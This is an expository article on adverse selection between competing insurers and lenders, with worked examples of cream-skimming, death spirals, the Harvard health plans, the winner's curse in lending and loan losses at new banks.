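# Adverse selection as pressure on lenders and insurers to adopt better predictive models

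## Adverse selection between competing lenders and insurers

Adverse selection is the tendency of a price or offer to attract customers who cost more than the firm expected. Lenders and insurers face it more than most sellers do, because at the time of sale a lender does not know whether a borrower will repay and an insurer does not know what a policyholder will claim. Economists usually trace the problem to customers who know things about themselves that the firm does not, but a rival firm can cause it too. A lender or insurer that predicts risk better than its competitor can offer lower-risk customers a lower price and leave the competitor with the higher-risk ones. In practice, competition pushes firms towards the best available predictive model, and away from human judgment, less strongly than this reasoning suggests.

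### Two insurers and the same drivers

In a hypothetical market, a thousand drivers want car insurance for a year. Half are careful and will cost an insurer €300 each on average, and half are risky and will cost €700. One insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges everyone €520, which is the average cost of €500 plus €20 for expenses and profit. This works as long as the insurer has no competitors.

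Now suppose a second insurer can tell the two groups apart. It adds the same €20 and quotes €320 to careful drivers and €720 to risky ones. The careful drivers switch to the second insurer for the lower price, and the risky drivers stay with the flat-price insurer because it charges them only €520. The flat-price insurer now collects €260,000 from 500 risky drivers and can expect to pay them €350,000 in claims.

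Each driver in this example takes the cheaper of two quotes, which doesn't require knowing how risky their own driving is. *Cream Skimming* (Cather, 2018) models the same situation, with an innovative insurer that collects new data, finds the low-risk customers whom its rivals overcharge, and wins them with a lower price. Insurance executives use the term "cream-skimming" for attracting a rival's low-risk customers with prices or offers aimed at them.

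The flat-price insurer loses money because its claims rise relative to its premiums, not because of its wage bill. Insurers' accounts separate claims from running costs. The loss ratio is claims as a share of premiums, the expense ratio is running costs as a share of premiums, and the combined ratio is the sum of the two. In the example, the flat-price insurer's loss ratio rises from 96% to 135%. Replacing staff with software may lower a firm's expense ratio, which is a good reason to do it, but that saving would exist even if the firm had no rivals.

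### How firms put a price on risk

The €300 and €700 in the example are expected losses, meaning the average cost a firm would bear over many similar customers. Car insurers commonly estimate the expected loss by multiplying the expected number of accidents by the expected size of a claim. *Competing under Information Heterogeneity* (Cosconati, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measures the risk of Italian drivers the same way. The premium, which is the price of the policy, has to cover more than the expected loss. The American Academy of Actuaries' *On Risk Classification* (2011) adds provisions for fluctuations in claims around the estimate, error in the estimate, expenses and profit.

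For a lender the bad event is default, a borrower's failure to repay as agreed. Suppose a bank lends €10,000 for a year to people who default 4% of the time, and recovers half the money when they do. Its expected loss is €200 a loan. The bank pays for this out of its interest margin, the gap between the rate it charges and the rate it pays for its own funds. With a margin of five percentage points, or €500, it has €300 left for running costs and profit. If a sharper competitor takes the safer borrowers and those who remain default 10% of the time, the expected loss is €500 and the margin is gone. (Lenders also face the winner's curse, the tendency of the firm that wins a customer to be the one that underestimated that customer's risk.)

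Underwriting is deciding whether to lend to or insure an applicant, and on what terms. A lender or insurer can make this decision using human judgment, a table of rules, a statistical model, or some mixture. Human review means that a person examines the case and can change the decision before it takes effect.

Much of underwriting is risk classification, which means sorting customers into groups with different expected losses so that the firm can price them differently. The American Academy of Actuaries describes a trade-off in how many classes to use. With fewer classes, the insurer has more past cases in each from which to estimate the expected loss, but a class that mixes unlike risks exposes the insurer to adverse selection. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, a 2023 draft standard for American actuaries, recalls the failure of assessment societies, which sold life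 insurance at rates that ignored age.

How a firm can sort applicants depends on the kind of information it holds. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to transmit impersonally, so that its content does not depend on who collected it. A payment history is hard information, while a loan officer's impression that an applicant was evasive about a previous business is soft information, which is difficult to reduce to data. This difference matters when comparing people with statistical models, because a model can use only recorded information, while a good underwriter may also know things that nobody has recorded.

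### Customers who know more and rivals who know more

The classic theories of adverse selection start from what customers know. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considered a used-car market in which only sellers know the quality of their cars. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars hold them back, which lowers the average quality and then the price. In Akerlof's numerical example, no car sells at any price, although each is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner. Akerlof saw the same process in medical insurance for people over 65, where every rise in the premium leaves a sicker group of applicants.

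Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, assumed that customers know their own chance of an accident and that no insurer does. They showed that a single policy for everyone cannot last, because a competitor could offer somewhat less cover at a lower premium, which only low-risk customers would prefer. If the market has an equilibrium, high-risk customers buy full cover at a high price and low-risk customers buy partial cover at a low price.

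The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the economics prize that Akerlof and Stiglitz shared with Michael Spence, describes the competitor's move in that model as cream-skimming. The term fits, even though the competitor makes no predictions about individual customers. All the insurers are equally ignorant of each customer's risk, and the customers sort themselves by their choice of policy. In the example of the thousand drivers, one insurer does the sorting, and the customers may not know their own risk.

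Guy Thomas, who works on actuarial science at the University of Kent, gives the two situations separate names. Informational adverse selection arises because customers know more about their own risk than the firm does. Competitive adverse selection arises because a rival firm predicts or prices risk more finely, whatever customers know. Thomas's best illustration of the competitive kind is the customer's address, which insurers have always needed for every policy. When one insurer starts to vary its prices by address, as happened with British annuities, its customers learn nothing new about their own risk. Any competitor that suffers does so because that insurer now uses a fact every insurer already had. The American Academy of Actuaries covers both kinds when it traces adverse selection to relevant information "not available to or not used by" one of the parties.

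The distinction between informational and competitive adverse selection matters because evidence about one tells us little about the other. Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, found that, for the most part, customers can't outpredict their insurers, markets don't collapse as good risks leave, and insurers don't ration cover for good risks. These findings seriously weaken the case for informational adverse selection but barely affect the case for the competitive kind. The usual statistical test compares an insurer's customers who bought more cover with those who bought less, after controlling for everything the insurer could observe, so it isn't designed to detect people who left for a cheaper rival.

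Competition between insurers is easier to isolate in Italian car insurance. The law requires every driver to buy liability cover and forbids insurers to refuse anyone. Hardly any contracts carry a deductible (the part of a claim that the customer bears), and claims almost never exceed the legal minimum of cover. Drivers therefore cannot stay out of the market or gain much from buying extra cover, but they can choose their insurer. Cosconati and colleagues studied 124,428 contracts that new customers in the province of Rome signed between 2013 and 2021, and used premiums and claims to infer how noisy each insurer's estimates of risk were. The estimates of the two least precise insurers were 50 to 55% noisier than those of the most precise one. Insurers with noisier estimates tended to have customers who were riskier on average, with a correlation of 0.78 across the ten largest insurers and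 a group of small ones.

Competitive adverse selection would produce this correlation, but it rests on eleven data points, and the noise is estimated from a model that assumes each insurer's price rises linearly with its risk rating. Differences in prediction also don't explain all of the sorting, because riskier drivers seem to have liked one of the two least precise insurers for reasons other than price.

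"Adverse" here means adverse to the firm. Thomas (2007), in *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification*, objects to the word for that reason. He gives an example in which insurance covers 39% of all losses when insurers charge low-risk and high-risk people separate prices, but 44% when a single price draws in more high-risk people. If too many low-risk people drop out in response, the figure falls to 36%. Thomas adds that competition moves insurers towards finer classification whether or not the public gains from it. A firm can therefore be under pressure to adopt a predictive model that doesn't benefit its customers as a whole.

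### The links in the argument

The argument that competition will force firms to adopt predictive models and give up human judgment combines five claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. A rival predicts better. Sorting customers into more groups is not the same as predicting their losses more accurately. What counts is the accuracy gap, the difference between two firms in how well they predict the losses of the same customers. An insurer that splits its data too thinly will end up giving discounts to drivers who were merely lucky. In Italy there is at least plenty of room for a real gap: the public scale that ranks drivers by accident record has 18 classes, and about 80% of policyholders are in the best one.

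2. Customers move. A lower quote achieves nothing if the customer never sees it or would rather stay put. Cosconati and colleagues found two insurers of similar size, with similar average claims, whose average premiums were about €80 apart in a market where the average was €478. It is hard to square this with the idea that everyone takes the cheapest offer.

3. The weaker firm loses money. Riskier customers cost more, but a firm may be able to charge them more, or may spend less on everything else. The less precise Italian insurers tended to have lower marginal costs of serving a customer (the correlation between noise and cost was −0.72). This was not because they handled claims cheaply. One of the two least precise insurers had the highest estimated cost per euro of claims in the whole group, yet it also gained the most from each new customer apart from claims, possibly because customers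 tend to stay or go on to buy other products. An insurer in that position can live with a bad pool of drivers for a long time.

4. Human judgment is the cause of the weakness. A firm may predict badly because it has little data, or the wrong variables, or an old model. The Italian insurers set their posted prices by algorithm and still differed widely in precision; in a survey of five of them, some used occupation, marital status or annual mileage and others did not. Sales agents then offer discounts, and Cosconati and colleagues think that in some firms the agents' knowledge of a customer's driving habits adds to precision, although they do not separate the agents' contribution from the algorithm's. If they are right, an insurer that removed its agents could make its accuracy gap worse. Cather reports that car insurers quickly copied two successful innovations, credit-based scores and telematics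 (pricing from data recorded while the customer drives). In both cases, though, the innovators brought new data into pricing, which is a different thing from replacing an underwriter's judgment.

5. Adopting a model is the best response. A firm that is losing its good customers could also buy the missing data and give them to its underwriters, specialise in high risks at a price that covers them, or change what it sells. In the mid-1980s Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Rhode Island feared that its younger and healthier subscribers would leave for health maintenance organisations, which offered more preventive care. As Siegelman recounts, it responded through its prices to employers. Those who offered only its traditional cover paid the lowest rate. Those who offered a rival organisation's plan as well paid more, and they paid most of all if they did so without also offering HealthMate, Blue Cross's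 own imitation of such a plan. The rival's doctors sued under antitrust law and lost. Blue Cross had found a way to defend its pool of customers without predicting anybody's health any better than before.

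## How a rival's finer price draws away low-risk policyholders

In the euro example, every careful driver took the cheaper quote at once. Real customers respond less uniformly, and how many leave determines whether an insurer with a single price has a bad year or loses all its low-risk business.

Like that example, Cather's model starts with a single price for everyone. This price covers the claims as long as the mix of customers stays the same, because low-risk customers overpay by enough to make up the shortfall on high-risk customers.

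One insurer then finds a new rating variable, a fact about customers it can use to vary prices. Werner and Modlin, in a textbook for actuaries, give the example of motorcycle insurance, where insurers originally ignored the rider's age. The first insurers to use age raised prices for young riders, lowered them for everyone else, and won many of the profitable adult riders from their competitors. They also made money on the young riders who stayed, since those riders now paid enough to cover their claims.

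An insurer can also attract low-risk customers without changing its prices, by using what it knows to choose which people to pursue. Siegelman repeats a rumour about an insurer that gave out application forms for elderly people's health cover only at a third-floor office with no lift.

### What the departing drivers take with them

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers and has no expenses. Half of them have expected claims of $500 a year and half $1,500, and everyone pays $1,000. A rival has found a variable that separates the two groups, and it offers the low-risk drivers coverage for $600. It can't beat the insurer's price for the high-risk drivers, because it would need to charge each of them at least $1,500.

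If 250 low-risk drivers accept the rival's offer, the first insurer keeps 250 low-risk and 500 high-risk drivers. It collects $750,000 in premiums but can expect $875,000 in claims, or about $1,167 a driver. Its expected loss is $125,000, even though no driver has become riskier.

Each driver who left had paid $1,000 and cost $500, so each took away $500 that had been helping to pay for the high-risk group. Across 250 drivers, that comes to $125,000, which is the insurer's whole loss. Of that, $100,000 goes to the drivers who switched, who save $400 each, and the rival earns the other $25,000. Total claims across the two insurers are unchanged, so the finer price has moved money without preventing any accidents.

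The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let L be the number of low-risk policyholders and c_L their expected claims, let H and c_H be the same for the high-risk group, and let s be the share of the low-risk group that switches. Then, for the insurer they leave:

average cost = [(1 − s) × L × c_L + H × c_H] / [(1 − s) × L + H]

With the numbers above this simplifies to (2,000 − 500s) / (2 − s).

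| Low-risk drivers who leave | Drivers who remain | Average cost | Loss if the price stays at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 125 | 875 | $1,071 | $62,500 |
| 250 | 750 | $1,167 | $125,000 |
| 375 | 625 | $1,300 | $187,500 |
| 500 | 500 | $1,500 | $250,000 |

Each departure adds the same $500 to the loss, but it raises the average cost by more than the previous one did. The first 125 departures raise the average by $71 and the last 125 by $200, because each low-risk driver who leaves is a larger share of a shrinking pool.

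### Raising the price

The insurer could raise its price to $1,167, which would cover its costs if all 750 remaining drivers stayed. But the increase widens the gap between its price and the rival's offer from $400 to $567 for the 250 low-risk drivers among them. If half of them now leave, the average cost rises to $1,300 and the insurer loses about another $83,000. Raising the price again has the same result, because each new price is based on the average cost of the current customers, and more of the low-risk ones then leave.

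The limit is $1,500, the price the insurer needs once every low-risk driver has gone. At that price it breaks even again, with half its former customers, who now pay 50% more than they used to. The worst outcome in this example is therefore a smaller insurer that specialises in high-risk drivers, provided it can survive the losses on the way there. (A real insurer would also have to spread its fixed costs over half as many policies.)

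The size of those losses depends on how quickly the insurer can change its price. Werner and Modlin describe two insurers that each have 25,000 high-risk customers, who cost $230 each, and 25,000 low-risk customers, who cost $130 each. One insurer charges everyone $180, and the other charges each group what it costs. Every year one customer in ten shops around and takes the lower price. The low-risk shoppers go to the insurer with two prices, and the high-risk shoppers go to the insurer with one, a flow that the example of the 1,000 drivers leaves out.

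In the first year the single-price insurer loses $250,000, so it raises its price to $185. By the fifth year it charges $197.20 and about 70% of its customers are high-risk. It is still losing about $164,000 a year because it always sets its price from the previous year's mix of customers. It still has 50,000 customers, so someone looking only at its size would not notice the problem.

These losses total about $1.02 million over the five years, which is modest for a firm that started with $9 million in premiums. But if a regulator had frozen the price at $180, the insurer would have lost that much in the fifth year alone. Werner and Modlin point out that many jurisdictions require approval for a price change, and that the delay makes the losses worse. They see three ways for the process to end: the insurer starts to classify its customers more finely, it becomes insolvent, or it settles for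 high-risk customers at a price that covers them.

### Why some low-risk customers stay

So far the number of drivers who leave has been an assumption. In practice, it depends on how much each driver would need to save before switching. Changing insurers takes time and paperwork, which economists call a switching cost, and some customers like or trust their current insurer.

If the saving that low-risk drivers demand before switching is spread evenly between nothing and $800, half of them leave at a price gap of $400, as in the example. If the insurer then resets its price to its average cost every year, the price rises to $1,167, $1,274, $1,364, $1,457 and finally $1,500, when no low-risk drivers are left. If the demanded saving is instead spread evenly between nothing and $1,000, only 40% leave at first, and the price rises to $1,125. It then rises in smaller and smaller steps and stops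 at about $1,230, where the insurer breaks even and still has 37% of the low-risk drivers.

A fairly small difference in how reluctant low-risk drivers are to switch thus determines whether the insurer's price settles or rises to the limit. The dividing line is close to $900, the amount by which the insurer's price would exceed the rival's if it charged $1,500. If some low-risk drivers would not switch even to save that much, the insurer never loses all of them.

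Siegelman quotes the health economist Mark Pauly, who noted that in theory a little adverse selection can make a market unravel, but that "only a little bit of consumer inertia is needed to reinstate it". That is too optimistic for these drivers, some of whom would have to turn down a saving of $900 on a policy that costs $600 elsewhere. It is more plausible when the groups are closer together, as in Werner and Modlin's example, where the gap can never exceed $100.

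Loyalty can protect an insurer for longer than switching costs can. A customer has to switch only once but saves every year, so one who thinks ahead will put up with a good deal of paperwork. Drivers buying their first policy, however, have no loyalty to any insurer. An insurer may therefore keep its loyal low-risk customers for years while most of its new customers are high-risk, and its average cost will rise gradually as the loyal customers die or give up their cars.

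Risk aversion is the preference for a certain cost over an uncertain one with the same average. A risk-averse driver with expected claims of $500 might pay $700 for cover rather than face the small chance of a ruinous bill. Where insurance is voluntary and the only alternative is to go without, this preference keeps low-risk people in a pool where they pay too much. But when a rival sells the same cover for less, a driver who switches is just as well insured as before, so risk aversion is no longer a reason to stay. The low-risk policyholders in Cather's model are risk-averse, and they can still leave for the innovative insurer. Risk aversion would hold them back only if they doubted that the rival would pay claims or feared that its price would jump at the first renewal.

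### Whether the process must end in collapse

Writers on insurance often describe the cycle of price increases and departures as a "death spiral", which ends when nobody can buy cover. Siegelman and Thomas both think this rarely happens.

Siegelman re-examines the standard examples. One is the assessment societies, which are usually said to have failed because young members tired of paying the same as old ones and left. The Actuarial Standards Board still cites their failure as a warning. But Herbert Emery's analysis of the Canadian societies' finances found many of them viable as late as the 1920s, and George Zanjani attributed much of the decline of American fraternal life insurers to solvency regulation. Another is New York's 1992 community rating law, which requires a health insurer to charge everyone in an area the same price whatever their age or health. Thomas Buchmueller and John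 DiNardo looked for a death spiral there and did not find even the beginning of one.

The American Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans of the 1950s are the example closest to Cather's model. They practised community rating, while their commercial competitors set each employer's premium by its workers' past medical expenses. Melissa Thomasson, whose study Siegelman reports, found that people in the Blues' group policies had no higher medical expenses than people in the competitors', although on the simple argument the competitors should have taken the healthy groups. Among customers who bought cover individually, however, the Blues ended up with the more expensive ones. The commercial insurers screened those applicants rigorously, while the Blues often asked only for a statement of health.

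Thomas adds that voluntary health insurance continues in Ireland and Australia under rules that forbid most risk classification, and that many markets have banned insurers from using people's sex or genetic test results without collapsing. In Thomas's models, the price settles well before only high-risk people remain insured. The spiral would go that far only if low-risk people were far more sensitive to price than high-risk people, which Thomas considers implausible.

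Most of this evidence is about rules that bind every insurer at once. A low-risk customer who dislikes the price must then pay it or go without cover, and many will pay. When a single insurer falls behind, that customer can buy cheaper cover from a rival. Thomas finds it implausible that low-risk customers across a whole market would be so much more sensitive to price than high-risk ones. That difference is ordinary when one insurer falls behind, because the rival's discount goes only to low-risk customers and the high-risk ones have nowhere cheaper to go. Siegelman and Thomas make a strong case that competitive adverse selection will not destroy car insurance, but an insurer with an outdated price can still lose its low-risk customers.

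### The Harvard health plans

The best-documented death spiral happened in Harvard University's employee health insurance. *Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) and *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) both trace it year by year. Harvard offered its staff a generous Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan with a wide choice of doctors, and several cheaper health maintenance organisations (HMOs) with tighter restrictions. Each plan had to accept any employee and charge them all the same price. Until 1994 the university paid more towards the generous plan than the others, and about 20% of the staff chose it.

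In 1995 Harvard began to contribute the same amount whichever plan an employee picked, though two unions held out until 1996. The extra cost to a family of choosing the generous plan rose from about $500 a year to $1,000. Those who moved to an HMO were 46 on average, and those who stayed were 50. The plan lost money, and Blue Cross/Blue Shield raised its premium for 1996 by about 16% after inflation. The generous plan then cost a family $2,000 more than an HMO, and its share of the staff fell to about 8%. The insurer's figures showed that the people who left at the end of 1995 had spent 20% less than the plan's average that year, while those who remained had spent 11% more. The plan lost money again in 1996, and Harvard and the insurer agreed to close it.

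In an earlier version of the paper, Cutler and Reber (1996) estimated that selection made the long-run fall in demand three times as large as the immediate one. On that estimate, the worsening pool caused two thirds of the eventual loss of members, and Harvard's original change caused the rest.

Thomas reads the case as selection against one plan among several, which is weak evidence about whether a whole market would collapse. Siegelman agrees, and the figures support them. Only 1 to 2% of employees gave up Harvard's insurance in a given year, so nearly everyone who left the generous plan was still insured. Blue Cross/Blue Shield replaced the generous plan with a new HMO, and three of the other HMOs added an option to see outside doctors, which 7% of members took in 1997.

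That makes Harvard more relevant to what can happen to a single insurer, but the case still doesn't fully match Cather's model. None of the HMOs had a better way of predicting medical costs or charged by individual risk. Employees sorted themselves by how much they valued the generous plan, and they began switching plans when the employer changed its subsidy. The case shows that a plan can lose its healthier members and close within three years, but not that a rival's finer price can cause this.

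Harvard's subsidy also sped up the spiral. Employees paid only about a quarter of the total premium, so once the university's share was fixed, a 1% rise in the premium added about 4% to an employee's bill. Cutler and Reber estimate that the plan lost about 2% of its members with each such rise. Drivers usually pay their whole car insurance premium, so a 1% rise adds only 1% to their bill.

Cutler and Zeckhauser compare Harvard with the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state and local employees in Massachusetts. Like Harvard, the Commission offered one generous plan and a range of HMOs, many of which Harvard also offered. The generous plan's premium was about $2,500 a year higher than an HMO's, but the state paid 85 to 90% of the premium for any plan, so an employee who chose the generous plan paid only about $600 more. About 30% of members were in that plan in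 the early 1990s, and 27% still were in 1997.

Healthier people were leaving this plan too, but slowly. Just under 2% of its members moved to an HMO each year, and their medical spending had been about 68% of the average member's. Departures on that scale would raise the average cost of the remaining members by only about 0.6% a year. Because the top 1% of patients account for nearly 30% of medical spending, losing members with small bills changes the average less than gaining a few very sick ones would. Since members were leaving slowly, the commission had time to cut the plan's costs. For example, it handed mental health care to a specialist company, and spending on that care fell from $25 million a year to $10 million.

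## Why the less informed lender wins the wrong borrowers

The insurers in the earlier examples covered everyone who accepted their price. Lenders turn many applicants away, and a person refused by one lender can try another. The second lender often doesn't know that a rival has already examined and refused the applicant, so it treats them like any other. The winner's curse arises this way in lending, and it is worst for a lender whose rival is good at spotting bad borrowers.

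### The same borrowers at two lenders

Suppose 1,000 people each want to borrow €1,000, and 100 of them are bad borrowers who will repay nothing. One lender uses a statistical model and approves 90% of the good borrowers and 20% of the bad ones. The other relies on human underwriters and approves 80% of the good borrowers and 40% of the bad ones. These figures are invented, and real underwriters may do better or worse. The two lenders' errors are independent given the borrower's type, so a bad borrower has a 40% chance of approval from the second lender whatever the first one decides.

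If the human lender is the only lender, it makes 720 good loans and 40 bad ones, so 5.3% of its loans are bad. If everyone applies to the model lender first, it refuses 90 good borrowers and 80 bad ones, who then apply to the human lender. The human lender's underwriters judge borrowers as accurately as before, approving 72 of the good ones and 32 of the bad ones, but now 30.8% of their loans are bad.

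| Who applies | Model lender's bad loans | Human lender's bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |
| Half of them first, then the other lender's rejects | 16 of 502 (3.2%) | 36 of 432 (8.3%) |
| Only the other lender's rejects | 12 of 174 (6.9%) | 32 of 104 (30.8%) |

The model lender also does worse when it comes second, but its share of bad loans rises only to 6.9%. The applicants start with one bad borrower for every nine good ones. The model lender refuses 80% of bad borrowers and 10% of good ones, so the ratio of bad to good is eight times higher among the applicants it refuses. The human lender refuses 60% of bad borrowers and 20% of good ones, so the ratio is only three times higher among those it refuses. How much worse a lender's applicants become therefore depends on how accurate the other lender is, and an underwriting team's loans can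 deteriorate because a rival has bought better software.

Borrowers have good reason to try the model lender first, because it can charge less. Ignoring running costs and the cost of funds, the model lender breaks even at an interest rate of 2.5% if it chooses from the applicants first. The human lender would need 5.6% if it chose first, and 44% if it could lend only to applicants the model lender had rejected.

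Even at equal rates, the order in which borrowers approach lenders may favour the better screener. Freixas, Hurkens and colleagues (2004), in *Interbank Competition with Costly Screening*, assume that borrowers know their own type. Good borrowers then go first to the bank that is better at recognising them, and bad borrowers go first to the bank that is more likely to make a mistake. The weaker bank loses money whenever the stronger one charges the same rate or less.

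### Why lenders cannot settle on a rate

The order in which borrowers apply to lenders depends largely on the interest rates lenders set. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, studied banks that each run an imperfect, independent test on every applicant and announce the rate at which they will lend to those who pass. If all the banks charge the same rate, any one of them can gain by charging slightly less. The lower rate attracts more borrowers, and better ones on average, because applicants go to the cheapest bank before other banks have accepted those who pass their tests.

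Suppose two lenders both screen as well as the human lender, and borrowers will pay at most 25%. If the lenders charge the same rate and split the applicants, each makes 432 good loans and 32 bad ones and breaks even at 7.4%. If one of them cuts its rate to 7.3%, it gets first pick of the applicants, makes 720 good loans and 40 bad ones, and earns about €12,600.

The other lender does slightly better by charging 25% to the people its rival has refused than by undercutting its rival at 7.2%. At 25% it makes 144 good loans and 24 bad ones, for a profit of €12,000, compared with about €11,800 at 7.2%. The first lender then has no reason to stay at 7.3%, since borrowers would still come to it first at 24.9%. So it raises its rate, and the undercutting starts again.

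No pair of fixed rates is stable in this example, and Broecker showed that the same is true in general under these assumptions. In the only equilibrium, each bank draws its rate at random so that its rivals can't reliably undercut it. Here the rates would lie between 7.2% and 25%, with half of them below about 10%, and each bank would expect to earn €12,000. With enough banks, expected profits fall to zero.

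Freixas and colleagues object that real loan rates don't fluctuate like this, and that a bank that drew the lowest rate would immediately want to raise it. They restore stable rates by assuming that each additional application costs more to screen than the last, so a bank that undercuts its rivals attracts more applicants than it can cheaply assess. The winner's curse remains, because each extra bank still gives bad borrowers another chance to pass the screening.

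### When only one lender can screen

In Broecker's model, all banks screen equally well. Hauswald and Marquez (2003), in *Information Technology and Financial Services Competition*, instead modeled an informed bank competing with one that has no screening technology. Both banks simultaneously quote each applicant a rate, and the applicant takes the lower one.

Suppose the model lender from the example competes with a lender that cannot screen at all. The blind lender would need to charge 11.1% to break even on all 1,000 applicants. If it quotes everyone 15%, the model lender can quote 14.9% to the 830 people it approves and refuse the rest. The blind lender then gets only the 90 good borrowers and 80 bad ones whom the model lender refused, and it loses €66,500.

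The blind lender can't stay out of the market either. If it did, the model lender would charge the maximum of 25%, and the blind lender could then quote 24.9%, take every borrower and earn about €124,000. Both lenders therefore have to be unpredictable. The model lender makes an offer to everyone it approves, at a rate between 11.1% and 25%. The blind lender quotes rates in the same range but makes no offer to about 38% of applicants. About 13% of its loans are bad, compared with 10% of applicants, and the interest on the good loans only just covers the losses.

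The blind lender's expected profit is zero, and the model lender's is €70,000. The model lender could earn that much by quoting 11.1% to everyone it approves, because the blind lender can never afford to go lower. Siciliani and Eccles (2024), in *Information disclosure and information acquisition in credit markets*, restate the general result for lenders whose funding costs may differ. When both lenders pay the same for their funds, it simplifies to:

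informed lender's expected profit per applicant = c × σ × (1 − μ)

Here c is what a lender must repay its own funders for each loan, and μ is the share of safe borrowers. The precision of the test, σ, runs from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one, and the test gives the right answer with probability (1 + σ)/2. A lender earns nothing from the test if there are no risky borrowers to avoid. If 10% of borrowers are risky and the test is right 90% of the time, the lender earns 8% of the loan per applicant from using it.

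When the less informed lender cautiously makes fewer offers and quotes higher rates, the informed lender can also charge more to good borrowers whom both lenders would want. Hauswald and Marquez accordingly found that a better ability to process information raises interest rates and bank profits, while easier access to information lowers interest rates and the returns from screening. In *Loan-Portfolio Quality and the Diffusion of Technological Innovation* (Hauswald and Marquez, 2004), the second bank may acquire the same screening technology. Once both banks can screen, they bid more aggressively for borrowers and the price of a loan falls.

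Which bank is better informed can vary from borrower to borrower. In *Competition and Strategic Information Acquisition in Credit Markets*, Hauswald and Marquez (2006) assume that a bank's ability to gather information depends on its distance from the borrower. A bank can then be well informed about borrowers near its branches but risk the winner's curse when it lends elsewhere. Hauswald and Marquez find that banks gather private information both to soften competition and to extend their market share.

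The winner's curse is hard to detect from interest rates alone. In a related model by Lamont Black, a bank competes for a rival's existing customers. The outside bank wins more of the bad firms but charges each type of firm less on average, so its overall average rate can be higher or lower than its rival's.

### When both lenders screen but one does it better

Most lenders that use human underwriters have some information about applicants, so the more relevant case is one in which both lenders are partly informed. *Fintech Lending and Credit Market Competition* (Chu and Wei, 2024) analyses two lenders with independent signals of different accuracy. If the gap in accuracy is large, the weaker lender makes no profit and sometimes rejects applicants who have passed its own test. If the gap is small, both lenders make offers to everyone who passes their tests, and both make a profit.

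Which side of this line the model lender and the human lender fall on depends on the highest rate borrowers will pay. If borrowers will pay up to 25%, the human lender offers a loan to every applicant its underwriters approve. It expects to earn about €3,100, compared with €28,500 for the model lender and the €12,000 it would have expected against a lender no better than itself. If borrowers will pay no more than 20%, the human lender expects to earn nothing, but it still turns away only about 4% of the applicants its underwriters approve. With so little profit or none, staff costs could still put it out of business.

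In Chu and Wei's full model, a new fintech lender (one that screens with new kinds of data and software) enters a market with two banks. The bank nearest to a borrower has some private information about them, and the other bank has none. The uninformed bank then stops bidding. If the fintech lender is much better at screening, the nearer bank may also start refusing people who pass its own test. Good borrowers who live far from their nearest bank can therefore find it harder to get a loan after a more accurate lender enters.

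### Cheaper funding as a defence

A lender that predicts badly may still have cheaper funding. Banks can use insured deposits, for example, while fintech lenders often depend on venture capital firms and hedge funds that expect high returns. *Lending Competition and Funding Collaboration* models competition between a bank that has cheaper funds but cannot screen borrowers and a fintech lender that can screen them perfectly.

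Each lender has a lowest rate it can afford to charge. For the fintech lender, this is its cost of funds, because it lends only to good borrowers. For the bank, it is the bank's own cost of funds plus enough to cover losses on the bad borrowers it can't identify. If the bank's lowest rate is still below the fintech lender's, the bank charges a rate that the fintech lender can't beat. Every borrower then accepts the bank's offer, so the bank avoids the winner's curse.

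The size of the funding advantage a bank needs depends on how common bad borrowers are. Suppose the bank pays 2% for its funds and bad borrowers repay nothing. If 10% of applicants are bad, the bank has to charge 13.3% to break even on all of them, so it is safe only if the fintech lender pays more than 13.3% for its money. If only 2% are bad, the bank breaks even at 4.1%, and a fairly ordinary funding advantage is enough. Mediocre underwriting is therefore more dangerous for a bank in markets where more borrowers default.

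When neither advantage dominates, both lenders randomise their rates and the bank suffers from the winner's curse. When the applicants are bad enough, the bank stops lending to them directly and the fintech lender charges the most that borrowers will pay. In the paper's extreme example, the fintech lender must repay its funders $1.50 for every dollar it borrows, and the bank only $1.00. The bank then does not lend directly if fewer than 54% of borrowers are high quality, and it serves the whole market if more than about 90% are.

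The bank in this model can also lend money to the fintech lender and earn interest. The paper cites the partnership between OnDeck, an online lender to small businesses, and Celtic Bank in Utah. A bank that funds its competitor benefits from the competitor's better screening without having to match it. It also competes less aggressively for borrowers, since it earns something even on those it loses.

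### Loan losses at new banks

These models predict that lenders make worse loans when borrowers have more places to apply. Sherrill Shaffer was the first to test this, using American bank data. The reasoning in Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, begins with identical banks and borrowers who keep applying until a bank approves them or all have refused. If there are n lenders like the human lender, a good borrower ends up with a loan unless all n refuse, which has a probability of 0.2ⁿ. For a bad borrower the probability is 0.6ⁿ. The share of bad loans across the market is then:

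100 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) / [900 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ) + 100 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ)]

This is 5.3% with one lender, 6.9% with two and 9.3% with five. With ten lenders it is 9.9%, and screening achieves almost nothing, because nearly every bad borrower eventually finds a lender who approves the loan.

A new bank should have an even harder time, because besides the usual applicants it attracts a backlog of people whom every established bank in town has already refused. Shaffer tested this using 475,027 quarterly observations of all American commercial banks from 1986 to 1995. The test used the net charge-off rate, the share of its loans that a bank writes off, less what it recovers later. Shaffer used a regression to compare this rate at banks in each of their first ten years with the rate at older banks, controlling for the calendar quarter and the size of the loan book.

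| Year of the bank's life | Net charge-off rate compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% lower |
| 2 | 20% lower (not statistically significant) |
| 3 | 97% higher |
| 4 | 81% higher |
| 5 | 85% higher |
| 6 | 102% higher |
| 7 | 56% higher |
| 8 | 37% higher |
| 9 | 40% higher |
| 10 | 28% higher (not statistically significant) |

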